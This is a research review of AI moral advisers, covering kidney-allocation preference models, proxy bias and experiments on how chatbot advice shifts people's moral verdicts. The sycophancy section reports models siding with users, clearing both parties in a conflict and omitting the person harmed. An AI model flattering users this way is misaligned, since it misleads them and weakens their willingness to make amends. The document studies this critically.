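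Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, use a weaker version, in which the observer's disapproval is evidence that an act is wrong but does not make it wrong. They argue that most people already accept the standard. People accuse their opponents of being ignorant, confused or biased, so they evidently think these faults make a judgement less reliable, even if they seldom look for them in themselves.

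Critics of ideal observer theory have long objected that no human could be an ideal observer. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) accept this in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* and propose building a machine that comes closer.

### An adviser that applies the user's own principles

The proposed artificial moral adviser would work much like an app that finds a cheap restaurant nearby, but some of the criteria would be moral, such as avoiding meat from intensive farms. The user would enter criteria, and the software would gather information, compare it with the criteria and recommend an option. Users who could not state their principles would answer questions about what they thought right in various situations, and the software would work out rules from their answers.

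Unlike Firth's observer, who judges what is right for everyone, the adviser would always give advice of the form "if these are your principles, then you should do this". Giubilini and Savulescu think this respects people's autonomy. The user's principles also give the software a way to select the relevant facts, since no real machine could gather them all.

Many of their examples involve missing information rather than bias. Someone who cares about the environment but puts a cup in the wrong bin has made a factual mistake that a good label would prevent. Their example about disease is closer to the biases in this report. In the 1990s, outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, even though they caused more illness and death. Sudden outbreaks alarm people more than slow ones. An adviser could estimate how far each disease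 would spread and point out that a quarantine conflicted with the government's own principles about liberty.

The proposal assumes that the adviser will give the same advice whenever it has the same principles, facts and request. That was a reasonable assumption about ordinary software in 2017, but it is not safe for language models, which some designers now use for this purpose, as in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*. A model that changes its verdict when someone moves its instructions would need a lot of testing before it could correct human judges.

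A perfectly consistent adviser would apply prejudiced principles as consistently as fair ones. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore want experts to build in some basic limits, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal. They admit that killing or stealing is occasionally justified, but argue that users in those rare cases would be no worse off than without an adviser.

Sometimes the advice will seem wrong to the user. Suppose someone enters utilitarian principles and the software recommends giving away most of their income. They might decide to give more than before, though less than the software recommended, or they might conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding. Giubilini and Savulescu count it among the adviser's main benefits that it helps users reach what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and judgements fit together. The software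 can reveal a conflict between a principle and an intuition, but the user has to decide which to give up.

### Advisers that ask questions

A Socratic adviser would leave the verdict to the user. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, proposed one as an alternative to earlier designs. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI could do more than human teaching to improve people morally only if it strengthened their ability to decide for themselves instead of steering their behaviour. A researcher who favours this approach told Nautilus that advisers that know users' values and recommend actions will not make them better at deciding. At the time of the interview, nobody had developed a Socratic adviser commercially, though some companies had contacted Lara about the idea.

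In the disease problem, such an adviser might take a user who has just chosen the programme that will save 200 people, describe the same programme as leaving 400 to die, and ask whether they still want it. It would not recommend either programme. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's instructions to reflect had no detectable effect, but they left people to imagine the other description for themselves. An adviser that shows people that description might do better.

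Like other tests of consistency, this approach does little to help someone who is consistently wrong. It also gives the designer some influence over the outcome, because a user will reconsider the points that the adviser's questions cover and may never think about the others.

The two kinds of adviser overlap. Giubilini and Savulescu's software would also ask questions, and its unwelcome recommendations are meant to make users think. Supporters of the two kinds disagree mainly about whether the software should then give a verdict. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, critics of verdict-giving advisers say that moral values keep changing with experience and culture, so software should help people to reflect and not act as an authority. That approach suits someone with a week to decide whether to report a colleague better than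 someone with five minutes.

### Who should get the kidney?

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a surgeon whose hospital woke him at 3 a.m. because a kidney donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to decide which of his patients should receive the kidney. He was half asleep, could not review the patients' charts and presumably liked some of the patients more than others. The researchers want to give doctors like him a prediction of what they would decide if they were rested, informed and unbiased.

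The researchers would begin by asking the public and medical staff which features of a patient should affect the decision and which should not. After tidying the list and checking it with new participants, they would ask people to choose between pairs of patients in which these features conflict. A computer would then fit a model that predicts each person's choices. The researchers infer each feature's weight from these choices because people seem to be better at naming the features that matter than at saying how much each one matters. Participants can also express indifference by choosing to toss a coin between the patients.

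In their early surveys, the vast majority of respondents said that race, gender, religion, wealth and several similar features should not count. Almost everyone accepted urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of a successful transplant. Respondents were divided on criminal records and on whether a patient had children or elderly relatives to support.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues carried out a small version of this plan in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). They asked 100 people to name four features that should count and four that should not, then kept the three most popular categories.

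| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count | What the next study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 | 30 or 70 years old |
| Health affected by behaviour | 53 | 5 | One alcoholic drink a month or five a day, before diagnosis |
| General health | 44 | 9 | No other major illness, or skin cancer in remission |

The figure for age is probably too high, because the instructions gave age as an example. The three features, with two values each, make eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Another 289 people chose between the patients in every pair, making 8,092 choices in all. Half of these people saw each pair in the reverse order.

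### From choices to scores

Freedman and colleagues analysed the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank players from the results of their matches. Each patient i has a score pᵢ, and the probability that a randomly selected person chooses patient i over patient j is:

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Four out of five people would therefore choose a patient who scores 1 over one who scores 0.25. This does not mean that people think saving the first patient is four times as important.

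In one version of the model, each disadvantage multiplies the score by a fixed factor. A 30-year-old who hardly drank and has no other illness scores 1. Being 70 multiplies the score by 0.089, heavy drinking by 0.132, and cancer by 0.291. (The paper's table seems to list six of the eight scores from this version against the wrong patients. They fit the formula only in order of patient number, which is the order used here.)

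Suppose patient A is 30, drank heavily before diagnosis and has had skin cancer. Patient B is 70, hardly drank and has no other illness. A's score is 0.132 × 0.291 = 0.038 and B's is 0.089. The model predicts that 0.038 / (0.038 + 0.089), or 30%, of people would choose A, so it recommends giving the kidney to B.

### Removing a feature

Some people think it is unfair to hold past drinking against a patient. If a hospital agreed, it could keep the fitted model but change the factor for drinking from 0.132 to 1, so that drinking no longer affected the score. A's score would rise to 0.291, the model would predict that 77% of people would choose A, and A would get the kidney.

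If a hospital instead deletes the drinking records and fits the model again, the influence of drinking can return. The participants knew who drank when they made their choices, so those choices still reflect it, and the model will use any other feature that helps predict the choices.

To see how, imagine that the records also give the side of the city where each patient lives. Half of all patients are heavy drinkers, and 90% of heavy drinkers live in the east, compared with 10% of the others. No participant cares where anyone lives. When people choose between an eastern and a western patient of the same age and health, there are three possibilities:

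| Eastern and western patient | Share of pairs | Eastern patient chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Only the eastern patient drank heavily | 81% | 11.6% |
| Both drank heavily, or neither did | 18% | 50% |
| Only the western patient drank heavily | 1% | 88.4% |

Overall, people choose the eastern patient 19.3% of the time. A model without the drinking records will therefore learn to multiply an eastern patient's score by 0.193 / 0.807, or about 0.24. If A lives in the east and B in the west, B gets the kidney again.

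| Model | A's score | B's score | Predicted to choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking counts | 0.038 | 0.089 | 30% |
| Factor for drinking set to 1 after fitting | 0.291 | 0.089 | 77% |
| Refitted without drinking, but with district | 0.070 | 0.089 | 44% |

The example keeps the factors for age and cancer fixed, although refitting would change them somewhat. It also assumes a very strong link between drinking and district. If 80% of heavy drinkers and 20% of the others lived in the east, the last figure would be 55% and A would still win. But in either case the model also penalises eastern patients who hardly drank, which the original model did not do.

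A feature that stands in for another in this way is called a proxy. Here the hospital can avoid the problem by keeping the drinking records while it fits the model, then removing the effect of drinking. That does not work if the people making the choices use a proxy themselves. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that a patient's postcode, which is correlated with race and wealth, could still influence participants who don't know the patient's race. Freedman and colleagues never mentioned race in their descriptions of patients, but they acknowledge that subtler forms of bias could remain.

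Leaving out postcodes is easy, because hardly anyone thinks they should count. Life expectancy is harder to leave out because, although it may differ between rich and poor patients and so act as a proxy for wealth, most people think it matters who will benefit longest from a kidney.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest checking for hidden bias by comparing the chances of, for example, black and white patients whose other features are equal. The result depends on which other features the check holds equal. In the refitted model above, a heavy drinker would win about 25% of the time against a light drinker of the same age and health, which clearly shows that drinking still matters. If the two patients also had to live in the same district, each would win 50% of the time and the bias would seem to be gone. The check therefore has to let the suspected proxy, here the district, vary. It also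 requires the hospital to have data on race or drinking, even though the model must not use them to rank patients.

### Using the scores

Freedman and colleagues tested their scores in a simulated kidney exchange, where patients whose donors are incompatible with them swap donors. The algorithm first found the largest possible number of transplants, then used the scores only to choose between solutions that achieved that number. This limit was sensible because nobody in the study had compared saving two patients with saving three.

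Without the scores, about 62% of patients of each type found a match over five simulated years. Using the scores barely changed the overall share, but the highest-scoring patients became nearly twice as likely to find a match as the lowest-scoring ones. Almost all of the change was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types. The results hardly changed when the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order. So in this system, a proxy would do the most damage when it reversed the order of two patients, as it did for A and B.

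The researchers do not recommend using these scores in a real hospital. They recruited participants online, offered only two values for each feature, and did not involve patients or doctors in setting the priorities.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest giving the surgeon at 3 a.m. a model trained on hundreds of his own earlier choices. If the model agreed with his first thought, he could be more confident in it. If it disagreed, he would have a reason to think again or consult colleagues, because tiredness or liking one patient more could have affected his judgement. Agreement is weaker evidence than they suggest. A surgeon who always undervalued older patients would have trained the model to do the same, so the two would agree because they shared that bias.

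The researchers also hope to correct for ignorance and confusion. They would give some participants more information than others, measure how it changed their choices, and use the difference to predict what everyone would choose if fully informed. They would similarly correct for the effects of wording and order by predicting what people would decide after seeing both versions of a case. They present these as rough suggestions and have not tested all of them.

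### What the fitted model misses

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney, to find out whether such models reflect how people decide. Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee and talked through three choices between patients. Two of the choices were the same for everyone and came from an earlier study in which many people had changed their answers when asked again.

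Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. A model that gives each dependent the same weight would count a second dependent as much as the first, which these participants did not do. Others considered waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

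The weight of one feature could also depend on another. Two participants thought children mattered only if they were young. Another gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were similar in other ways. Many participants said that assigning weights best described their approach, but they could not say what the weights were.

These findings are compatible with Freedman and colleagues' results, even though multiplying three factors reproduces the order of all eight patients in their study. A feature with only two values cannot show whether people apply a threshold, and averaging across 289 people hides the differences between them, so a model can predict a group's choices well without describing how any member decides.

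Whether a simplified model is good enough depends on its use. A hospital that only wants to know which patient most people would choose can use one if its predictions are accurate. But the hospital needs a better model to explain to a patient why they did not get the kidney, because an explanation based on the simplified one might cite reasons that nobody holds. Interviews have limits too, as Keswani and colleagues recognise, because people may not mention everything that influences them.

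Four participants changed their minds during the interviews, and six were unsure of some of their answers. A model fitted to all of a person's choices averages out a change of mind as if it were noise. If the person had thought of a better reason halfway through, the "correction" would move their judgement back towards a view they had given up. Noise and learning look the same in a list of choices, so researchers would have to ask people why their answers changed.

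### Would people lose the skill of judging for themselves?

Some critics fear that people who depend on a moral adviser will get worse at judging for themselves and then fail to notice when the adviser is wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that the danger is exaggerated, that designers can reduce it, and that fewer moral mistakes would be worth the risk. They compare the adviser to satellite navigation, which drivers often rightly trust over their own sense of direction.

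The comparison also helps the critics. A driver who always follows directions has little reason to learn the roads, but will at least find out on arrival if the directions were wrong. Someone who allocates a kidney to the wrong patient may never find out. One of Keswani and colleagues' participants liked the idea of following a computer because it would spare them regret and guilt. That would relieve an exhausted surgeon, but guilt can also make people reconsider a decision.

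Whether a surgeon decides before or after seeing the model's recommendation may matter a great deal, because deciding first still requires the surgeon to practise making decisions, and seeing the recommendation first may not. Most of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed wanted something like the first arrangement. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. The next section describes experiments on whether people keep thinking for themselves once they have received advice.

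### Whose principles should the machine use?

An adviser that applies the user's own principles makes sense for personal decisions, such as what to have for lunch. It is less suitable for a surgeon deciding who receives a kidney, because the patients have not agreed to the surgeon's principles and the one who doesn't get the kidney may die. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that the public should have a say, partly because it pays for public hospitals, and that experts are not always wiser than everyone else. They suggest combining models of many individuals into a model of the group, but admit that it is unclear which of several ways to do this is best.

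A group model still goes against some people's views, because "removing the features that people reject" in practice means removing those that most people reject. Freedman and colleagues included age because 80 participants thought it should matter and only 10 thought it should not. Those 10 may regard the result as age discrimination, as several of Keswani and colleagues' participants did. In the fitted model, age has the largest effect of the three features.

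Conitzer (2023), a computer scientist who worked on both kidney studies, raises the further objection in his lecture slides that a machine that learns from people can at best judge as well as people do now. He replies that a group model might still do better than any individual, because the others would outvote each person's errors. But as with a panel of machine judges, voting cannot remove a prejudice that most participants share.

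Keswani and colleagues suggest borrowing from citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of people discusses a policy question before making a recommendation. Through discussion, members hear objections they would not encounter in a survey. They may still disagree, and someone still has to choose the members.

### What people say and what they choose

The kidney method uses participants' stated views to decide which features count, and their choices to decide how much each one counts. When the two conflict, the stated views take priority. If participants agree that wealth should not matter but tend to choose richer patients, the researchers remove the effect of wealth. This seems right for wealth, because the participants themselves would call its influence a bias.

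Correction is less clearly right for one of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed, who had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant should not count. While comparing two patients, this participant began to treat the hours as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter." The method would correct this as a lapse, but the participant had a reason, and it may have been a good one that only occurred to them when they made a real comparison.

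Always trusting choices would be worse, since it would treat every prejudice that affects people's choices as a priority. Always trusting statements is also unreliable, because people may give the answer that sounds respectable or may not have thought about the question. A better approach would be to use the fitted model to find where a person's choices and statements conflict and then ask them about it, as a Socratic adviser would. Someone who learns that they have been favouring patients who can work longer hours might be embarrassed and want the influence removed. They might also explain that they use working hours as a sign of a patient's quality of life, in which case the model should measure quality of life directly.

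## What happens to people's judgement when a machine advises them?

In experiments, people's verdicts move towards the advice they receive, and telling them that it comes from a machine makes little difference. Supporters of moral advisers expect users to weigh the advice and decide for themselves, but many people do not notice its influence. Chatbots also tend to take the user's side, and people who receive this support are surer that they were right and less willing to apologise than people who are criticised. Researchers have much less evidence on whether advice can make people's verdicts less biased.

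### Contradictory advice about the trolley

In December 2022, two weeks after its release, ChatGPT gave contradictory answers when asked whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked it the question in several wordings, each in a new conversation. They kept three answers that argued for the sacrifice and three that argued against it, and tested how these answers affected people.

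In the study, 1,851 Americans each read about either the trolley or the footbridge dilemma, along with one of the six answers. Half of the versions attributed the answer to ChatGPT, and the other half attributed it to a moral adviser without mentioning ChatGPT. Participants then judged whether the sacrifice was right.

The advice shifted people's verdicts on both dilemmas. In the footbridge case, most people approved of pushing after reading an argument for it, and most disapproved after reading an argument against it. Advice labelled as ChatGPT's had almost as much influence as advice from the supposed moral adviser. It may have had slightly less in the footbridge case, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

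The effect on ordinary readers is probably smaller than these results suggest. Only 767 participants (41%) could say afterwards both what the advice was and who had given it, and the researchers had decided beforehand to analyse only those people. Advice is unlikely to influence people who barely read it. Excluding people after they have seen the advice can also unbalance the groups, for instance if people remember advice better when they agree with it.

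Participants also underestimated the influence. When asked whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice, 80% of them said yes. But the researchers had assigned the advice at random, so people who read opposite advice should have held similar views on average beforehand. If participants could discount the advice, their guesses about what they would have said without it should have been similar too. Instead, the guesses differed according to the advice, usually by about as much as the actual verdicts did. Participants thought that only 67% of other people would have reached the same judgement alone.

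Krügel and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT corrupts its users' moral judgement. Their experiment had no group without advice, so it cannot show how far either argument moved people from the view they would otherwise have held. But because the arguments contradict each other, they cannot both have improved people's verdicts. Advice that varies at random adds noise, since two people with the same views can reach different verdicts. A chatbot that gave everyone the same answer would push all its users in one direction, which would help only if the answer was right.

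Later evidence suggests the influence varies with the decision. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) ran two studies with 1,925 participants in total and found that ChatGPT's advice worked much like an expert's. The advice had less effect on decisions based on negative emotions, and no effect when it recommended taking a small reward immediately. People who worried more about making mistakes were easier to influence, but trust in AI did not predict who would follow the advice.

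### Do people agree less with a machine?

Advice might have less influence if people recognised a machine's arguments and distrusted them. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) examined whether people do either, using 60 scenarios from earlier psychology experiments. Thirty people and two versions of GPT-3.5, davinci-002 and the newer davinci-003, gave yes-or-no answers with short justifications. Another 230 people then read about 45 answers each, guessed whether a person or an AI had written them, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and the justification. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess.

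Participants identified the author correctly 64% of the time when the machine answers came from davinci-002 and 71% of the time when they came from davinci-003. Guessing would give about 50%. They associated long answers with machines, and typing errors and words such as "I" with people. In a third version of the test, where GPT-3.5 had shortened davinci-002's answers and added typing errors, participants found the author harder to identify but still did better than chance.

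The table shows whose answers participants agreed with more in the first two versions of the test combined. The results depend on whether the researchers sorted the answers by their real author or by the author participants guessed.

| Kind of scenario | By real author | By guessed author |
|---|---|---|
| No moral issue, such as when to buy a computer | People | People |
| Impersonal dilemma, such as the trolley | No clear difference | People |
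| Personal dilemma, such as the footbridge | Models | People |

The advantage in the last row was statistically significant only for davinci-003, which was less willing than people to endorse the harmful act in personal dilemmas. People endorsed these acts least, so participants may have agreed with the model because it gave a popular verdict rather than because it argued better about hard cases. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not classify the answers by the type of moral reasoning behind them, which makes these explanations hard to separate.

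The last column seems to show a bias against machines, similar to the machine judges' lower agreement with statements attributed to Chinese people. Garcia and colleagues suggest that people favour their own group, in this case humans. However, participants formed their own beliefs about the author, so some may have concluded that a machine wrote an argument because they found it cold or unconvincing. Words such as "lives" and "save", which suggest weighing harms against benefits, predicted disagreement. In the answers with added typing errors, participants also took such words as a sign of AI, even though the models were no more utilitarian than people overall.

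Krügel and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the labels at random, and they found that the label hardly changed the advice's influence. Garcia and colleagues asked whether participants agreed with an answer but, unlike Krügel and colleagues, did not test whether it had changed their minds. Garcia and colleagues' study was also not preregistered, and it used models that are several generations old, so its detection rates are weak evidence about current models.

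### Advisers that take the user's side

Random advice is sometimes right by luck, and a user who asks twice may notice that the answers contradict each other. Sycophantic advice is harder to catch because it repeats the user's own mistakes. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models for social sycophancy, its term for excessively protecting the image users want to have of themselves.

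When asked for general advice, models offered emotional validation in 72% of replies, compared with 22% of people's replies. Models avoided direct guidance in 84% of replies, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88%, compared with 60%. These differences are not necessarily faults. A new mother who asks how to make friends, for example, may welcome some reassurance before suggestions.

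The researchers tested for a fault by checking whether a model would support both sides of the same conflict. They took 1,591 posts from "Am I the Asshole" in which the forum had cleared the narrator, and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other party's point of view. In one post, a daughter had refused to help her mother after her mother told her she knew nothing. In the rewritten version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother, but GPT-4o cleared both.

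The score is the share of pairs in which the model clears both narrators:

moral sycophancy = (1/N) Σ cᵢ c′ᵢ

Here N is the number of pairs, cᵢ is 1 if the model clears the original narrator of pair i and 0 otherwise, and c′ᵢ is defined the same way for the other party. The product cᵢc′ᵢ is 1 only when the model clears both. The average was 48%, close to the 45.3% that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found for Gemma before retraining.

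*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats siding with both people in a dispute as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because it requires inconsistent moral judgements. But a model can get a high score for other reasons. In the main test, models could only answer that the narrator was or was not at fault, so a model that judged nobody to be at fault would have to clear both narrators, and its judgements would be consistent. A model that tended to choose the "not at fault" label whatever the story would also clear both, for reasons unrelated to pleasing the user.

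The third possibility is that the rewritten story leaves out what the other party did wrong. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured sycophancy rate by 13 percentage points. This was a five-week course project, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but the problem is plausible and the rate remained substantial.

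Better evidence comes from posts that nobody rewrote. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the narrator to be at fault. On average, the models cleared the narrator in 51% of cases. The forum's users had reached their verdict from the same one-sided account, so missing details cannot explain the difference. The researchers describe the human rate as 0% only because they selected posts with that verdict, and individual readers would surely have cleared some of the narrators.

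This is compatible with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that models blamed narrators slightly more when the narrators defended themselves. Models may judge narrators leniently in general but more harshly when they justify themselves.

*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that on moral dilemmas, models adjusted to views close to their own but not to views beyond a certain distance, which varied by model. A user with an extreme view may therefore meet resistance, while one whose view is only slightly off gets agreement and has less reason to suspect that the adviser is being agreeable.

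The Reddit tests used models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so current rates may differ. Replies in a chat window may also differ from those researchers get by prompting a model directly. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* notes that developers commonly optimise chat products for warmth and rapport, which overlap with what ELEPHANT measures.

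### What agreeable advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues followed their Reddit test with three experiments on a total of 2,405 Americans. In the first two, each participant imagined being the narrator of one of four posts. The forum had blamed the narrator in all four, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done, then wrote a message to the other person in the story. In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that took either their side or the opposite side.

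Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they had been in the right. They also rated how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows the average rating after supportive advice minus the average rating after critical advice.

| Experiment | Participants | In the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
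| Imagined conflict, labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The researchers' percentages imply that the averages in the first experiment were about 3.3 after criticism and 5.3 after support, on either side of the midpoint of 4. Which side the typical participant took therefore depended on the reply. In the live chat the averages were about 4.2 and 5.2, so both groups still tended to think they had been in the right. People probably have firmer opinions about their own conflicts than about a stranger's.

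The messages to the other person showed a similar difference. After criticism, 75% of the messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after support. This is useful because writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than ticking a box. However, participants never sent the messages, and the paper describes the analysis as exploratory.

The experiments lacked a group that received neutral advice or no advice, so the gap could come from support raising people's confidence, criticism lowering it, or both. The experiments therefore do not quite show that agreeable chatbots make people more self-righteous. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing baseline, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

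The comparison is weakest in the live chat. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the instructions for both chatbots in their preprint of the same title. One chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Neither had to consider what the user had done, so the critical chatbot was no more impartial than the agreeable one. The researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous real conflicts, and nobody had judged these independently. Some participants who felt less in the right after criticism may have been right.

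Participants nevertheless preferred the supportive replies, rating their quality 9% to 15% higher and trusting the adviser more. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Such preferences can also affect training. For ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues examined collections of the ratings that developers use in fine-tuning and found that these reward socially sycophantic behaviour.

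Supportive replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This may be partly why they reduced users' wish to make amends, although the researchers did not vary this omission separately. It may also explain why users do not notice the problem, since a reply can be kind, fluent and accurate about everything the user said while leaving out the person they hurt.

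### When would advice reduce a bias?

An adviser can change many verdicts without making any of them less biased. Suppose that a share w of people adopt whatever the adviser recommends and the rest ignore it. If a framing effect produces a gap between people's answers to two wordings of a problem, the gap after advice is:

gap after advice = (1 − w) × people's own gap + w × adviser's gap

The disease problem is a good example because the effect is large. The first row of the table repeats Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results for philosophers. The other rows show what would happen if 40% of them, a figure invented for illustration, followed an adviser.

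| Adviser | Gamble, deaths wording | Gamble, lives wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Always recommends the gamble | 87% | 59% | 28 points |
| Always recommends the safe programme | 47% | 19% | 28 points |
| Recommends whichever option the wording favours | 87% | 19% | 68 points |

An adviser whose recommendation doesn't depend on the wording makes people more consistent, and does so equally well whichever programme it recommends. The two recommendations cannot both be best, so greater consistency is not enough to show that people are choosing better. An adviser that reacts to the wording as people do, but more strongly, makes them less consistent. This is a real danger with chatbots, because users usually describe a problem in the same words they use to think about it, and so give the chatbot the frame that has already influenced them.

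Sycophancy makes matters worse because the advice depends on the user's own opinion. If a user blames their partner and the machine agrees, the user may treat this as confirmation, even though it is almost no evidence that the partner is at fault.

To find out whether advice reduces a framing effect, researchers would have to vary both the wording of a case and whether people receive advice. Krügel and colleagues varied the direction of the advice, Cheng and colleagues varied whether it was supportive, and Garcia and colleagues studied agreement with finished answers. These experiments give good evidence that advice changes verdicts, but they did not measure whether it reduces order effects, framing effects or omission bias.

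Cheng and colleagues' experiment with imagined conflicts comes closest to such a test because the forum's verdict, that the narrator was at fault, provides a standard. By that standard, participants who read criticism judged better than those who read support. But the researchers already knew the verdict and had GPT-4o write the criticism to match it. The experiment therefore shows that a machine can lead people towards a verdict chosen in advance, but not that a chatbot would find the right verdict by itself. GPT-4o had originally sided with the narrator on the same stories.

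### Safeguards for people who receive advice

In two experiments that randomly labelled advice as coming from a person or a machine, people followed both about equally. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, participants who thought a person had written the reply rated it higher and trusted it more, but the label made no detectable difference to how far the reply changed their sense of being in the right or their willingness to make amends. People can apparently rate an adviser lower and still be influenced by it. Telling people that they are talking to a machine therefore does not seem to protect their judgement, though there are other good reasons to do it.

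If people judge an argument partly by its supposed author, hiding the author might help them concentrate on the argument, as it does with machine judges. But Garcia and colleagues' participants often worked out the author from the style, and sometimes guessed wrongly. The source also can't be hidden from someone who has asked a chatbot a question. Hiding it could be more useful for a hospital committee that receives several written opinions, some from a machine, after an editor has put them all into the same style.

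Cheng and colleagues' first experiment compared friendly, informal chatbot replies with neutral ones and found no detectable difference in how participants judged the conflict. Developers should therefore not expect to reduce a chatbot's influence by making it sound less friendly if it still tells people the same things.

A person could write down a verdict before asking a machine for advice. They would then at least have a record to compare with their later view, which would be useful because Krügel and colleagues' participants were so bad at estimating what they would have thought alone. Keeping the first verdict from the machine would also help, because the machine would have less to agree with. However, the experiments described here collected verdicts only after participants had received advice, so they cannot show whether judging first helps. It might even do harm if people become attached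 to their first answer. Language models became more biased on the OMIT dilemmas when they had to answer before reasoning, although people may not respond in the same way.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that chatbots should give arguments on both sides, or that users should learn to ask for the other side. They tested neither idea, and the evidence from related experiments is mixed. Supportive replies tended to leave out the other person's point of view, so a reply that included it might well reduce the harm. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no detectable benefit from asking people to consider both sides on their own, though reading a good opposing argument may work better.

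Krügel and colleagues also propose that chatbots decline questions that require a moral stance. They acknowledge that a chatbot can easily learn to recognise the trolley problem but may miss the moral side of an ordinary question. For example, someone who asks how to word a message to a colleague may not realise that the message is unfair, and a chatbot that only improves the wording helps them send it.

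In ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by rewriting the user's request in the third person, training models further, and using models tuned for truthfulness, with mixed results. They also point out that users may sometimes want affirmation, so a model that never gives any could be a worse adviser for someone who has done nothing wrong and needs to be told so.

Warning people that a chatbot tends to side with whoever is asking might work better than telling them that it is a machine. Many users evidently do not know about this tendency. According to the preprint, people mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to the agreeable chatbot as after talking to the critical one. In the second experiment, supportive advice had more influence on participants who saw the adviser as more objective. The researchers did not assign these perceptions, however, so other differences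 between participants could explain the result.

### Helping a group instead of advising one person

A machine can also help people reach a view together. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one such system, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a group write down their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafts statements that it predicts the group will support. The members rank the drafts and criticise the winner, which the model then revises.

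This design avoids some of the problems with personal advice. The model cannot please everyone by siding with one member, because the members disagree and all read the same statement. Members also write their opinions before they see a draft, so each has a record of their initial view.

Like a panel of judges, the group can dilute one member's peculiar view but not a bias that all its members share. The system is designed to find common ground, so its success at this does not measure bias.

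In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an assistant that only suggested ways to phrase messages during divisive political conversations online. One person in each conversation received the suggestions and could accept, change or ignore them. In a randomised trial, the assistant improved the other person's rating of the conversation and made both people more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither person's position on the policy changed.

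The last result is reassuring for anyone worried about machines manipulating people's opinions. It also means the assistant did not correct any bias in those opinions, at least during one conversation. Better conversations might correct bias over time, if people who listen to their opponents notice considerations they had missed, but the trial did not test this.

A mediator that writes the group's statements has more power than an assistant that suggests polite wording. Every member reacts to the same draft, so if its wording favours one option, it may push the whole group the same way. The organisers could check for this by asking half the groups the reverse question, for example whether to keep a law instead of whether to repeal it, and comparing the statements the groups endorse.

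## Why can the reduction not be complete?

Every remedy so far has left some bias behind, and better methods would remove only part of what remains. Three of the obstacles are logical. Nobody can find a bias without a standard, a verdict's consistency cannot prove that it is right, and no even-handed rule can combine every possible set of individual verdicts without sometimes producing a contradiction. Two other obstacles are mainly practical. The people and models that supply answers for checking verdicts have biases of their own, and a judge who learns to ignore irrelevant details may start to ignore relevant ones.

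### No bias without a standard

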